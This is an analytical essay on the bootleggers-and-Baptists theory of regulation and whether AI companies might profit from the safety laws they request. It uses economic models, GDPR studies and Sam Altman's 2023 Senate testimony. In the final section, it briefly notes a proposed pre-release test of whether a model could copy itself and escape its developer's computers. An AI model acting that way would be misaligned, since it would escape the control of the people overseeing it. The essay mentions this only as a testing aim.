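# Bootleggers and Baptists coalitions in AI safety legislation

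## What the bootleggers and Baptists theory says

The American economist Bruce Yandle proposed the bootleggers and Baptists theory in 1983 to explain where regulation comes from. He argued that lasting rules tend to have support both from people who believe the rule is right, whom he called Baptists, and from people who expect to profit from it, whom he called bootleggers. The names come from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptist churches campaigned for these laws on religious grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, did better when legal bars and shops had to close.

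Yandle and others have since applied the theory to pollution, tobacco, health insurance and the 2008 bank bailouts. Since 2023, people have also used it in arguments about AI safety laws, because some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have asked governments to regulate them. It is usually used there to accuse a company of being the bootlegger, with worried scientists as its Baptists. Whether the accusation is fair depends a good deal on what Yandle claimed, which is more specific than the slogan.

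### Where the theory came from

In 1976 Yandle took leave from his university to join the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which advised the US president. He reviewed rules proposed by federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation. As Yandle tells it in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he arrived thinking that regulators made expensive mistakes because they didn't understand economics, and that teaching them a little supply and demand would save the country billions. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money.

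When Yandle talked to the regulators, he found that many of them already knew quite a lot of economics. More surprisingly, the companies that had to obey the rules did not always oppose them. Some feared that Yandle and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He returned to his university unable to reconcile this with the economics he thought he understood.

Yandle eventually stopped assuming that regulators were trying to keep costs low for society. He concluded that they were minimising their own costs, including those of making mistakes, enforcing rules and annoying legislators with local industries to look after. He also argued that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competitors, new technology and losses that threaten profits and jobs. A carefully written rule can provide that protection while the public sees only its stated purpose. He illustrated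 this briefly with Sunday closing laws, which bootleggers support, Baptists support and lobby hard for, and regulators like because they are easy to administer.

Yandle offered no evidence in that article that actual bootleggers had ever lobbied for a Sunday closing law. Richard McKenzie, a former colleague, felt "short-changed" when he reread it because he had expected details of the original coalition. He writes in Boudreaux and Meiners' *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020) that the idea drew on Yandle's youth in Georgia, where people commonly talked about bootleggers in the woods who backed the churches' campaigns.

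In *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, the economist Jeremy Horpedahl later found something very similar in mandatory disclosure reports from Arkansas counties that were voting on whether to legalise alcohol. Liquor stores in neighbouring counties where alcohol was already legal often formed coalitions with churches and other religious organisations. The stores provided most of the money. The churches sometimes gave money too, but they also made non-monetary contributions. The shopkeepers were licensed, but they were still bootleggers in Yandle's sense, which depends on motive.

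### "It takes both"

*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), which Yandle published sixteen years after his first article on the theory, states it in the form that people now usually cite. Yandle wrote that durable social regulation evolves when two distinctly different groups demand it. Baptists make the moral case in public, while the much less visible bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on moving the rule through the political system. He argued that neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough alone.

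McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, use the standard division between social regulation, which covers health, safety, security and the environment, and economic regulation, which covers prices, output and conditions of entry in particular industries. AI safety laws are mostly social regulation. A requirement that companies hold a licence before training a model would have features of both, since it would aim at safety by controlling who may enter the business.

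McLaughlin and colleagues argue that naked self-interest is politically dangerous. Amazon won about $3 billion in public subsidies for a second headquarters in New York City, then cancelled the plan after a local backlash. They argue that more money would not have solved the problem, because a company in this position lacks moral cover and has to get it from somewhere. According to the John Locke Foundation's summary of a book that Yandle later wrote with his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, most voters don't follow the details of a rule because each of them bears only a tiny share of its cost. They do want some assurance that the government is doing the right thing. Baptists give them that assurance, which leaves the bootleggers to work on the details more or less unobserved.

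Yandle's argument that moral appeal alone is not enough is weaker, at least as he states it. He seems to think that a good cause without money can't get a bill through committees and past its opponents. This is plausible for a technical rule that few people care about, but less obvious for an issue that angers many voters, and critics have raised this objection.

Yandle added some more particular claims in 1999, and these do most of the work when people apply the theory to a bill.

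Bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care mainly about the principle. A bootlegger likes a ban on Sunday sales because it reduces his competition. He would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking because it would lose him customers, though a Baptist might welcome it. Yandle therefore looks for signs of the bootleggers' influence in the text of a law, such as a requirement to use a named technology rather than achieve a required result, stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt existing businesses. His main example is a 1977 US rule that made new coal-fired power stations install costly scrubbers even if they burned clean coal.

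Yandle's 1983 article offers another explanation for some of these clues. Regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave less room for error, so a law that prescribes one technology for everybody could come from either a bootlegger's influence or an official's preference for simplicity. Tougher treatment of newcomers is better evidence of bootleggers because it is harder to explain by that preference. But it could also reflect a real difference in costs, since refitting an old plant can cost much more than building a new one to a higher standard.

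Yandle also claims that bootleggers can rely on Baptists to police the rule. A churchgoer can report a bar that opened on a Sunday without the awkwardness a bootlegger would face. In the environmental cases that interested Yandle, campaigners sue over technical violations of a statute, which also protects established producers from cheaper competitors. The producers neither pay for these lawsuits nor appear in them.

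A politician can serve both groups with a single vote. The moral appeal lets voters feel good about endorsing a value they share, and the bootleggers help pay for the politician's reelection in return.

The two groups needn't conspire, meet, like each other, or even know that they're on the same side. The Baptists can also be right. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness while it enriches bootleggers, and the theory is about how the law passed and what shape it took. The people who developed the theory tend to see such coalitions as bad. Much of their work appeared through the Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center, which both favour free markets, and that judgement comes more from their general view of government than from the theory.

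### How it differs from capture and rent-seeking

Yandle placed his idea at the end of a line of theories about regulation. According to the oldest, public-interest theory, governments regulate to fix problems for the public's benefit. This theory describes what one might hope for, but its predictions are rather poor. Capture theory replaced it. In regulatory capture, a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it should control.

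George Stigler, a Chicago economist, found this too vague. Many interest groups would like to capture any given regulator, so a useful theory has to predict which of them will succeed. In the tradition that Stigler's 1971 article helped to start, the likely winners are groups with a large stake in the outcome, because they have the most reason to inform themselves and organise. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that no group gets everything it wants. Regulators and politicians also answer to voters, so they balance competing demands and serve the public interest at least in part.

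Yandle described his contribution as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman, explaining how arguments about the public interest can themselves serve private interests. A purely economic theory of regulation, in which money is supposed to decide the outcome, doesn't easily explain why anyone bothers with moral rhetoric. Yandle's answer is that the rhetoric makes it politically easier to give bootleggers what they want.

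The bootleggers and Baptists theory describes who demanded a law, whereas capture describes whom a law or regulator serves. Such a coalition can exist without capture, and capture can occur without a coalition. An honest agency may faithfully enforce a rule that bootleggers helped to write, and an industry may take over its regulator years after the passage of a law it fought hard against.

Rent-seeking is spending to gain income through government favour rather than by producing more or better goods or services. Economists call the extra income a "rent". Bootleggers are rent-seekers by definition, but many rent-seekers, such as a firm that lobbies quietly for a tax break, have no Baptists. McLaughlin and colleagues treat the Baptist as a way of making rent-seeking less risky.

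Politicians can also get something from an industry by threatening it with a harmful law, which economists call rent extraction. A company that supports a bill may be seeking a favour or trying to limit the damage. Smith (2015) admits in *How the Affordable Care Act Empowers HHS to Cartelize the Health Care Industry* that the line between the two is often thin.

The Baptists in Yandle's theory sincerely opposed Sunday liquor sales, and would have done so even if there had been no bootleggers. This distinguishes them from a front group, which an industry sets up or controls so that its own views seem to come from somebody independent. Calling a campaigner a Baptist in this sense concedes that the campaigner is sincere, which is easy to forget when people use the term as an insult.

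The definition of a Baptist varies slightly. According to the Carolina Journal, the later book by Smith and Yandle defines a Baptist by "an avowed higher moral purpose or desire to serve the public interest". A company that only professes a moral purpose would meet this definition, but Yandle's original theory would count it as a bootlegger. Defining the groups by motive seems better, though motive is much harder to observe than rhetoric.

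### Four forms and a broker

In their 2014 book, also titled *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Smith and Yandle sort these alliances into four forms by how closely the two sides work together.

In the covert form, the bootlegger himself makes a moral case for a commercial cause. Sloboda (2017), in a review of *Bootleggers and Baptists*, gives the example of an industry that asks for import limits, saying that consumers need protection from poor-quality foreign goods. The limits also raise the price of the industry's own products. This form may involve no real Baptist, which seems to conflict with the claim that both groups are needed. A defender could answer that both arguments are needed but one speaker can make them.

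Sources describe the noncooperative form differently. The John Locke Foundation and the Carolina Journal both describe bootleggers and Baptists who pursue the same end separately. In Sloboda's version, one of the groups splits and a faction sides with the other group, as when firms with a new technology join campaigners against firms that still use the old one. *Baptists, Bootleggers & Electronic Cigarettes*, an article in a Yale law journal on regulation, describes a case that fits the simpler description. Cigarette makers supported tighter rules on e-cigarettes because e-cigarettes threatened their sales, while anti-smoking organisations wanted to stop demand for e-cigarettes from growing. The two groups had been enemies for decades and did not need to reconcile to support the same rules.

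In the cooperative form, the two sides knowingly help each other, typically with bootleggers directly supporting Baptist groups. The Arkansas coalitions of liquor stores and churches are the clearest example, because disclosure reports record who paid.

The coordinated form adds a third party, usually a political leader, who puts the coalition together. Sloboda's example is President Clinton, who brought the housing industry and campaigners for home ownership together to press for looser lending standards. Smith's example is the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. The Obama administration began recruiting doctors' groups, patient groups, unions, drug companies and insurers early on, partly because industry opposition had helped to defeat an earlier reform. A senator asked the largest drug companies what they were "in for", meaning how much of the law's cost they would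 bear in return for the customers it would bring them. Sloboda lists the same law under the cooperative form. The four forms evidently overlap, and the classification of a case depends on how much weight one gives to the politician's role.

In 2007 Yandle and several co-authors called that politician a "televangelist", after the preachers who raise money on American television. Their example was the 1998 settlement between the big US cigarette companies and 46 state attorneys general, who were suing over the cost of treating smokers. According to the Mercatus Center's summary of *Bootleggers, Baptists and Televangelists*, simple coalitions leave political gains unclaimed because the two sides want different things and find it hard to bargain. A broker who can deal with both sides claims those gains and keeps some. In the tobacco case, the attorneys general and the private lawyers who worked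 with them stirred up the health campaigners and then bargained with the tobacco companies. Smokers and small tobacco firms lost, and so did the health campaigners, because the states spent little of the money on discouraging smoking. Yandle's group thought this worse than an ordinary bootlegger and Baptist coalition, which has to go through a legislature whose members voters can punish.

Bootleggers don't always win. Health insurers won a legal requirement that people buy their product and defeated a proposed government competitor. But they failed to block a provision that hurt them financially, and they turned against the bill too late to stop it. Smith lists too little moral support and a government bent on extracting money from them among the reasons bootleggers fail. So a bootlegger is someone who expects to profit from a rule, even if that expectation turns out to be wrong. A company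 that ends up better off because of a rule isn't a bootlegger if profit played no part in its decision to support the rule.

### Why bootleggers might pay Baptists

In the cooperative form, a bootlegger may fund the Baptists' campaign. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, modeled this formally and concluded that the best subsidy is greater than zero unless a certain set of conditions holds. To sketch the reasoning without his algebra, suppose a rule is worth V dollars to a bootlegger and passes with probability P, which rises with both the bootlegger's lobbying and the Baptists'. Giving the Baptists another dollar pays whenever it raises V × P by more than a dollar. If the rule is controversial, the bootlegger's own lobbying may persuade nobody, so the dollar has more effect if the Baptists spend it. The subsidy may not pay if the Baptists respond to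 each gift by raising that much less elsewhere, or if news of the gift would ruin their credibility. Shogren's more important conclusion is that the subsidy creates a "moral smoke screen", which makes it extremely hard to tell how much of the lobbying for a rule is rent-seeking and how much is public-spirited. Estimates that count only what industry spends under its own name may therefore be too low. Because the money can simply expand a sincere campaign, finding it in a campaigner's accounts doesn't show that the campaigner is insincere.

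### Could anything refute it?

Yandle wrote in 1999 that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", which he considered a point in the theory's favour. Others have found this suspicious. McKenzie recalls that colleagues who heard the idea over coffee at Clemson University kept asking what was wrong with it because it seemed "too neat and settled".

One worry about the theory is that almost every rule benefits someone. Banning a product increases sales of its substitutes, and requiring inspections creates work for inspectors. Anyone who starts from an existing law and looks for a person who gained from it will nearly always find one, and can then call that person the bootlegger. If no one turns up, the theory allows for hidden bootleggers. Adam Smith said in an interview with Rick Reviews Books (2014) that failing to see the bootlegger doesn't show that he isn't there. That's true, but if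 people use this defense too often, the theory can't be proved wrong.

The claim comes in several strengths, which makes it harder to assess. In the 1999 version, both groups were necessary. The 2014 book, as Sloboda reports it, argues that successful regulation sometimes requires a respectable public-spirited group to cloak a self-interested one, and the word "sometimes" makes that very hard to contradict. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, quotes a much bolder line from the same book, that moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries are "like a sailboat without a breeze".

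Dwight Lee, an economist who admires the theory, thinks its bold claim is false. His counterexample is laws against "price gouging", meaning steep price rises after a disaster such as a hurricane. Lee doubts that local shops want these laws, which may keep outside sellers away but also hold down the shops' own prices. He thinks voters' anger drives the laws without an organised moral campaign, because politicians know that voters detest price gougers and will punish anyone who looks soft on them.

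I think Lee's argument works against the sailboat line but is weaker against Yandle's 1999 claim, which was about social regulation. A price cap is usually classed as economic regulation. Lee also relies on what merchants would probably want, without records of what they lobbied for. Still, if angry voters can get a price law passed without help from bootleggers, it's hard to see why they couldn't get a safety law passed.

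The theory is more convincing when someone uses it to make a prediction in advance, as McLaughlin and colleagues did. They reasoned that if moral cover makes lobbying safer, political spending should have more effect on social regulation, where cover is easy to find, than on economic regulation. They matched US industries' campaign contributions and lobbying from 1998 to 2012 with a yearly count of the federal rules that applied to each industry. They used a university research centre's existing classification of agencies as "social" or "economic", so they couldn't adjust the categories to suit the answer. They report that the data confirmed the prediction. This supports the idea that moral arguments help lobbyists on average, but it doesn't show that any particular rule needed both bootleggers and Baptists.

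A direct test of the 1999 claim would start with every health and safety rule that a legislature passed in a given period, so that no rule was picked for its bootleggers. Researchers would find out which rules were still in force twenty years later, then look at lobbying and funding records from before they passed. If many of the survivors had no organised backer with money at stake, or if rules with both kinds of backer lasted no longer than rules with only one, then durable rules don't need both. The test has to count groups that worked for a rule, because merely benefiting from one is too common to mean anything. It also needs a fixed definition of "durable". Yandle ended his 1983 article by remarking that the saloon was still around, and usually on Sundays too, so even his model coalition had not kept its law in force everywhere.

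Yandle's claim about details implies that a bootlegger's support for a bill should depend on the clauses that benefit it. If those clauses are removed, the bootlegger should lose interest, while the Baptist should continue to support the bill. A company that keeps putting money and effort into a bill after losing everything it stood to gain is not behaving like a bootlegger. Applying this to AI companies requires first working out what a company could gain from a safety rule it has to obey.

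## How a safety rule can profit a company it binds

In the early 1990s, US rules to protect the northern spotted owl restricted logging across the Pacific Northwest. The timber company Weyerhaeuser said it had limited logging on 320,000 acres to comply. The rules also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and lumber prices rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81 percent more than a year earlier. Yandle, who took the story from a 1992 newspaper report, notes that the company employed wildlife biologists to search for owl habitat outside its own timberland.

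Weyerhaeuser profited from logging restrictions it had to obey, because they took far more timber away from other suppliers than from Weyerhaeuser. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, which means gaining because competitors' costs rise by more than one's own. A law that makes AI companies test their models or publish safety plans could have the same effect, depending on how large the costs are and who pays them.

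### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, where a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing is expensive, especially for a big company, which loses money on more sales than its victim does. It also pays off only if the company can recover its losses later. Raising competitors' costs makes them sell less immediately, so the company can raise its price or sell more even if none of them leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, added that the company doesn't necessarily need classical market power.

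A compulsory product standard may shut competitors out while costing the company that wanted it almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, US makers of brand-name drugs lobbied for rules that put generic drug makers at a disadvantage, according to Hviid and Olczak (2015), *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*.

Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm that sets the price and many small firms that follow it. They show that a strategy is profitable if it raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its current output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds an amount ΔMC to what the small firms spend on making one more unit. The price then rises by

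ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ (εs × (1 − σ)))

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how readily customers buy less when the price rises, and εs measures how readily the small firms produce more. If the dominant firm has half the market, ε equals εs, and the rule adds $9 to the small firms' costs, then the price rises by $3. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $3.

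If customers can easily switch to something else, demand is elastic (ε is large) and the price hardly moves. An AI company would therefore gain little from a rule that burdens its domestic competitors if its customers could switch to a foreign model the rule doesn't cover.

### A worked example

Many costs of complying with a safety rule are fixed, meaning they don't depend on how much a company sells. A company has to write one safety plan whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The same cost takes a bigger share of a small company's earnings, and if it exceeds those earnings, the company has a reason to leave the market.

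Suppose three companies sell the same AI service, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. The two large companies spend 10 to supply each unit, and the small one spends 20. All three choose how much to sell at the same time, which economists call Cournot competition.

A company in this market makes the most profit by selling a quantity equal to the price minus its own unit cost. If the price is P, the three companies together sell (P − 10) + (P − 10) + (P − 20), or 3P − 40. P is also 100 minus that total, so P is 35. Each large company sells 25 units at a profit of 25 per unit and earns 625. The small company sells 15 units at a profit of 15 per unit and earns 225.

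Now a safety rule costs every company a fixed amount K for things like staff and testing. The companies first decide whether to stay in the market, then choose how much to produce.

| Rule | Who stays | Price | Each large company nets | Small company nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 35 | 625 | 225 |
| K = 200 | All three | 35 | 425 | 25 |
| K = 250 | The two large companies | 40 | 650 | 0 |
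| K = 300 | The two large companies | 40 | 600 | 0 |
| K = 250, small company exempt | All three | 35 | 375 | 225 |

If K is below 225, every company can cover it and every company is worse off. The price doesn't move, because K has no effect on the cost of supplying one more unit. Once K passes 225, the small company leaves. Each large company then sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900 before paying K, so it does better than its original 625 as long as K is below 275. Above 275 the large companies lose too. (If K passed 900, only one company could cover it. That company might come out ahead as a monopolist, but neither large company could count on being the survivor.)

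At K = 250, customers lose 312.5 from the higher price and from the five units they no longer buy. The small company loses its 225, and the two large companies together gain 50, so customers and companies lose 487.5 overall. The rule is worth having only if it prevents more harm than that. It might prevent much more, but the large companies gain the same 50 however much harm it prevents.

The gain is small, and a company seeking the rule for profit could easily fail to get it. Each large company gains at most 50, when K is just above 225. If K is just below 225, the small company stays in the market and each large company loses nearly 225. The gain also depends on the rival being weak. If the small company could supply a unit for 15, it would earn about 352, and its departure would add only about 336 to each large company's earnings. Any K high enough to drive the small company out would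 then cost each large company more than it gained.

A much smaller K can drive out a small company that already has large fixed costs. If each of the original three companies already spends 220 on training its models, the small company nets only 5. A K of 10 then drives it out and leaves each large company 265 better off. Training the most capable models is expensive, so even a fairly light safety law might drive out a struggling developer. However, the example ignores that a start-up with patient investors can run at a loss for years.

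Hviid and Olczak prove a related result for identical companies. It depends on the first few competitors reducing a company's profit more than later ones do. In the market above, if every company had a unit cost of 10, each would earn 900 before fixed costs with two companies in the market, 506 with three and 324 with four. Suppose there are three and anyone may enter. Fixed costs must be at least 324, or a fourth company would have joined, so each of the three earns at most 182 after fixed costs. A rule that raises total fixed costs to just over 506 forces one company out and leaves the other two with nearly 394 each. A remaining company that lobbied for the rule more than doubles its profit, even though it pays the same costs as its rivals.

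This works only if the lobbying company stays in the market. Hviid and Olczak argue that its rivals would expect it to stay, since it would make no sense to raise everyone's costs and then quit. They also show that in Cournot competition a lower cost may be enough to exclude a rival. If the small company in the original example expects the large ones to sell 30 units each whatever it does, it can earn at most 100. A K slightly above 100 then drives it out, and each large company nets almost 800.

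If a rule instead raises the cost of each unit sold, and by the same amount for everyone, all three companies in the example lose. The large companies gain if the rule adds more than twice as much to the small company's unit cost as to theirs. For instance, if it adds 1 to each large company's unit cost and 6 to the small company's, the price rises to 37 and each large company earns 676. The small company stays in business but earns only 121.

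### Thresholds

Lawmakers can exempt small companies by applying the rule only above a threshold of computing power, spending, revenue or capability. In the example, an exempt small company stays in the market and the price stays at 35. Each large company pays K, so it loses at any K.

At K = 250, a large company nets 375 if the small one is exempt and 650 if it isn't. The exemption therefore costs each large company 275, while its profit under a rule with no exemption differs by only 25 from its profit under no rule. A large company with purely commercial motives would care far more about who is exempt than about whether a law passes.

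The exemption raises the total loss to customers and companies from 487.5 to 500, because the small company keeps making units that the large ones could make for less. Customers and the small company lose nothing, so the large companies bear the whole loss. The small company also doesn't have to follow the safety rule, which is a serious drawback if its models are dangerous.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that when an industry is easy to enter, rules that bind only established companies may push activity towards less scrupulous providers. A company above a rule's threshold can use this argument to call for a lower threshold, and the argument can be right even if the company would also profit.

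Each kind of threshold exempts different companies. A revenue or spending threshold exempts start-ups and universities, even if they build something dangerous. A computing-power threshold covers a start-up that does one enormous training run but not a rich company that trains a small, efficient model. Curl and Rozenshtein note that computing power is easy to measure but could become a poor guide to danger if better algorithms allow smaller training runs to produce harmful capabilities. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, but a developer may have to pay for tests to find out whether it is exempt.

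Thresholds can also discourage growth. Suppose the small company cuts its unit cost to 10. With no rule, it would expand to 22.5 units and earn 506. If the law exempts companies that sell 20 units or fewer, and K is 250, the company stops at 20 because it earns 467 there and would earn only 256 by expanding and paying K. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

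### Six kinds of AI safety rule

The size of K and the companies that pay it vary a good deal between the rules that people have proposed for AI.

Under a licensing rule, a company needs government permission before it may develop or release a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed this to the US Senate in 2023. An applicant must pay to apply and then wait for a decision, and the wait hurts most if it has nothing else to sell. Companies that already hold licences gain from each refusal or postponement. Yandle saw this in medicine, where consumer groups that defend a cautious drug approval process also help the companies whose drugs are already approved. Licensing can exclude even a company that could easily afford the paperwork. If the regulator turned down the small company in the example and the licence cost the large ones 20 each, they would net 880, far more than any K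 could bring them in the main version of the example. Requiring licences only for the most capable models would leave small developers alone, but it could still protect licence holders from the next company to approach the frontier.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, say licensing could strengthen incumbents. They also think it would be hard to define a safety standard for a general-purpose model without knowing what people will use it for. If they're right, officials would have a lot of discretion, and an established company with lawyers and contacts in government would probably handle that more easily than a newcomer.

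Mandatory testing is closest to the worked example, because a test for dangerous capabilities costs about the same however many customers the model will have, and the cost recurs with each new model. A developer that already tests its models voluntarily pays little extra, so K may be 230 for the small company and only 50 for the large ones, which would then net 850. If the law requires fresh approval whenever someone alters a model or puts it to a new use, much of the cost falls on businesses that adapt other companies' models. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, warns that this would slow industries that hope to save money with AI. A threshold on the original model doesn't help these businesses unless it also covers their changes.

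A company that must be audited pays the outside auditor's fee and the wages of the staff who answer the auditor's questions. In a Cato Institute paper that generally argues for regulatory restraint, Levine expects regulatory capture to appear mainly in audits and impact assessments, because large companies have legal and compliance teams, which start-ups and open-source developers often lack. Auditors have a more obvious interest, since the law makes other companies buy their services. Guha and colleagues consider auditing effective but expensive, and doubt that any US agency is ready to do it. Applying the rule only to developers above a certain size removes most of the advantage to large ones, though auditors would presumably want that size set low.

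A duty to publish a safety plan and follow it costs much less, at least for a company that already has a plan. In the example, K is probably well below 225, so every company stays and loses a little. A company could still gain if the law forced careless rivals to spend what it already spends on safety. That depends on enforcement, and Curl and Rozenshtein observe that outsiders have difficulty checking whether a company's internal practices match its public commitments. A threshold matters less here than for the other rules, because being exempt saves a company less.

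Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. The expected cost tends to grow with the number of users, so it doesn't burden small companies the way a fixed cost does. A single large judgment could bankrupt a small developer but do little damage to a large one. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so a developer with few assets may have less to fear from a disaster than a rich one. Liability could therefore favor either large or small developers. Large developers would gain more reliably from a law that put liability on the businesses or individuals who use their models. Exempting small developers from liability is harder to defend than exempting them from other requirements, because the people they injure would bear the loss.

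Limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, burden the developers and users of those models. Companies that sell access to models on their own servers lose nothing, and the limits remove a cheap substitute for their product. This resembles Salop and Scheffman's product standard that costs its sponsor almost nothing. There can still be good reasons for the limits. Curl and Rozenshtein say that open-weight models may ease worries about concentrated power while making it harder to restrain malicious users and enforce rules. If the limits apply only above some level of capability, weaker open models can still compete.

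### Yandle's warning signs

Yandle's clues in environmental laws were technology standards, grandfather clauses and stricter rules for newcomers, all of which raise rivals' costs. A technology standard does so most effectively if a company already uses the technology or, better still, owns a patent on it. The 1977 scrubber rule pleased interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because new power stations could no longer avoid the expense of scrubbers by burning cleaner western coal. Yandle contrasts such rules with performance standards, which favour innovators because they let companies find the cheapest way to achieve a result.

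For AI, a technology standard might require a particular test suite or a specific watermarking method, which marks AI output so that software can recognise it. A company that had developed the method would have a head start. A rule that let companies use any convincing evidence to show that a model can't help someone make a weapon would leave competitors more room, but it would be harder to enforce.

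A grandfather clause that covers only existing AI models probably matters less than one that covers existing power stations. A power station may run for decades, but AI developers replace their models quickly, so an exemption for last year's model soon stops being useful. A clause that exempted existing companies, or gave them licences automatically, would benefit them much more.

The clearest sign that an AI law favors established companies would be stricter rules for newcomers, such as making first-time developers wait for approval while established ones certify their own models. A size threshold generally favors newcomers, since most start small and fall below it. Including one in a bill is some evidence that large companies didn't write the bill to keep small ones out, though they may still want to keep out rivals near their own size.

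### What compliance has cost in practice

Whether a company profits from a rule that binds it depends on how large K is compared with what the weakest competitor earns. Levine argues that AI audits and assessments favour large companies, but he doesn't estimate what they cost a company of any size. A useful estimate would give the cost of a particular law separately for large and small developers. Without one, the best guide is an older law that people often compare with AI regulation, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It limits how companies use personal data and carries fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

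*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two studies of the GDPR's cost. Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR reduced technology companies' profits by about 2.1 percent without reducing their sales, and that smaller companies bore more of the burden. Demirer and colleagues found that companies in the EU stored 26 percent less data than comparable US companies and did 15 percent less data processing, consistent with data becoming about 22 percent more expensive. A 2.1 percent loss is much smaller than the one in the worked example, where the cost wipes out the small company's profit. But an average can obscure the effect on a few companies that were already close to failing, which a fixed cost would push out of the market.

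Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected competition among companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They took the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, for a total of 27,303 different sites. Their software opened each homepage from what looked like a French address and recorded which suppliers the page contacted. They did this once just before enforcement began on May 25, 2018, then 13 more times until December.

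One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the average website had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4. Small suppliers lost more than large ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares and runs from near 0 for many tiny companies to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171, and it rose 25 percent in advertising. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, concentration among suppliers fell.

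By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its starting level, though advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version that *Management Science* later accepted, reports the same pattern. The study compares the same sites before and after the law took effect. It had no control group because the law also affected how sites outside Europe treated European visitors. The sudden change in the first week is therefore more convincing than the later changes, which other trends could have influenced. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and sites may have relaxed their compliance when they noticed. The study has no price data, so it can't show that anyone paid more.

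The large suppliers gained here without fixed costs driving anyone out. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites, which had to decide whom to trust with their visitors' data, favoured big suppliers for better products or for better compliance, which would limit the websites' own legal risk. Something similar could happen with AI if a hospital or bank that is liable for its AI system's mistakes decides that a famous developer is the safer choice. A threshold that exempted small developers wouldn't prevent this, and might make it worse if customers took the exemption to mean that nobody had checked the product.

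Suppliers of privacy compliance software gained too. The number of sites using them more than doubled by the end of the year, though from a very low base, and their market became 56 percent more concentrated. The study recorded who gained but not who lobbied, so it doesn't show that Google or anyone else supported the law for profit.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that small websites were vulnerable, but that the law's effect on how much people used a site didn't change steadily with the site's size.

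*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that none of the studies it reviews measured the privacy that people gained, since that benefit doesn't appear in companies' accounts, so the studies can't show whether the GDPR was worth its cost. Weighing costs against benefits would be even harder for an AI safety law meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, because a year without one could mean that the law worked or that there was little danger.

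## The 2023 calls to license AI developers

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to consider licensing the developers of the most capable AI models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier and GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time, in March. Altman's request looks like a bootlegger's at first sight, because a licensing requirement can keep out even a competitor that could afford a licence, but much depends on the details of what he asked for.

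One of the two other witnesses was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a prominent critic of the large ones. The other was Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Durbin told the witnesses that he couldn't recall large corporations ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

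### What the witnesses asked for

In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) instead referred to "licensing or registration". Registration would let a developer proceed after telling the government what it is doing, whereas licensing would make it wait for permission. A fairly mild law could therefore have satisfied OpenAI's written proposal.

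Senators pushed Altman towards a stricter version. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody in the United States can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether OpenAI's tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for it. Graham then proposed an agency that could also take a licence away and put a company out of business, and Altman agreed.

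Soon afterwards John Kennedy, another Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and Altman gave the fullest account of his scheme. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass safety tests, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit the results. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer these rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job, but offered to recommend people. A company that helps choose its regulator is well placed to capture it, but Kennedy had raised the question, and many of the people who understood the largest models in 2023 worked for the companies that built them.

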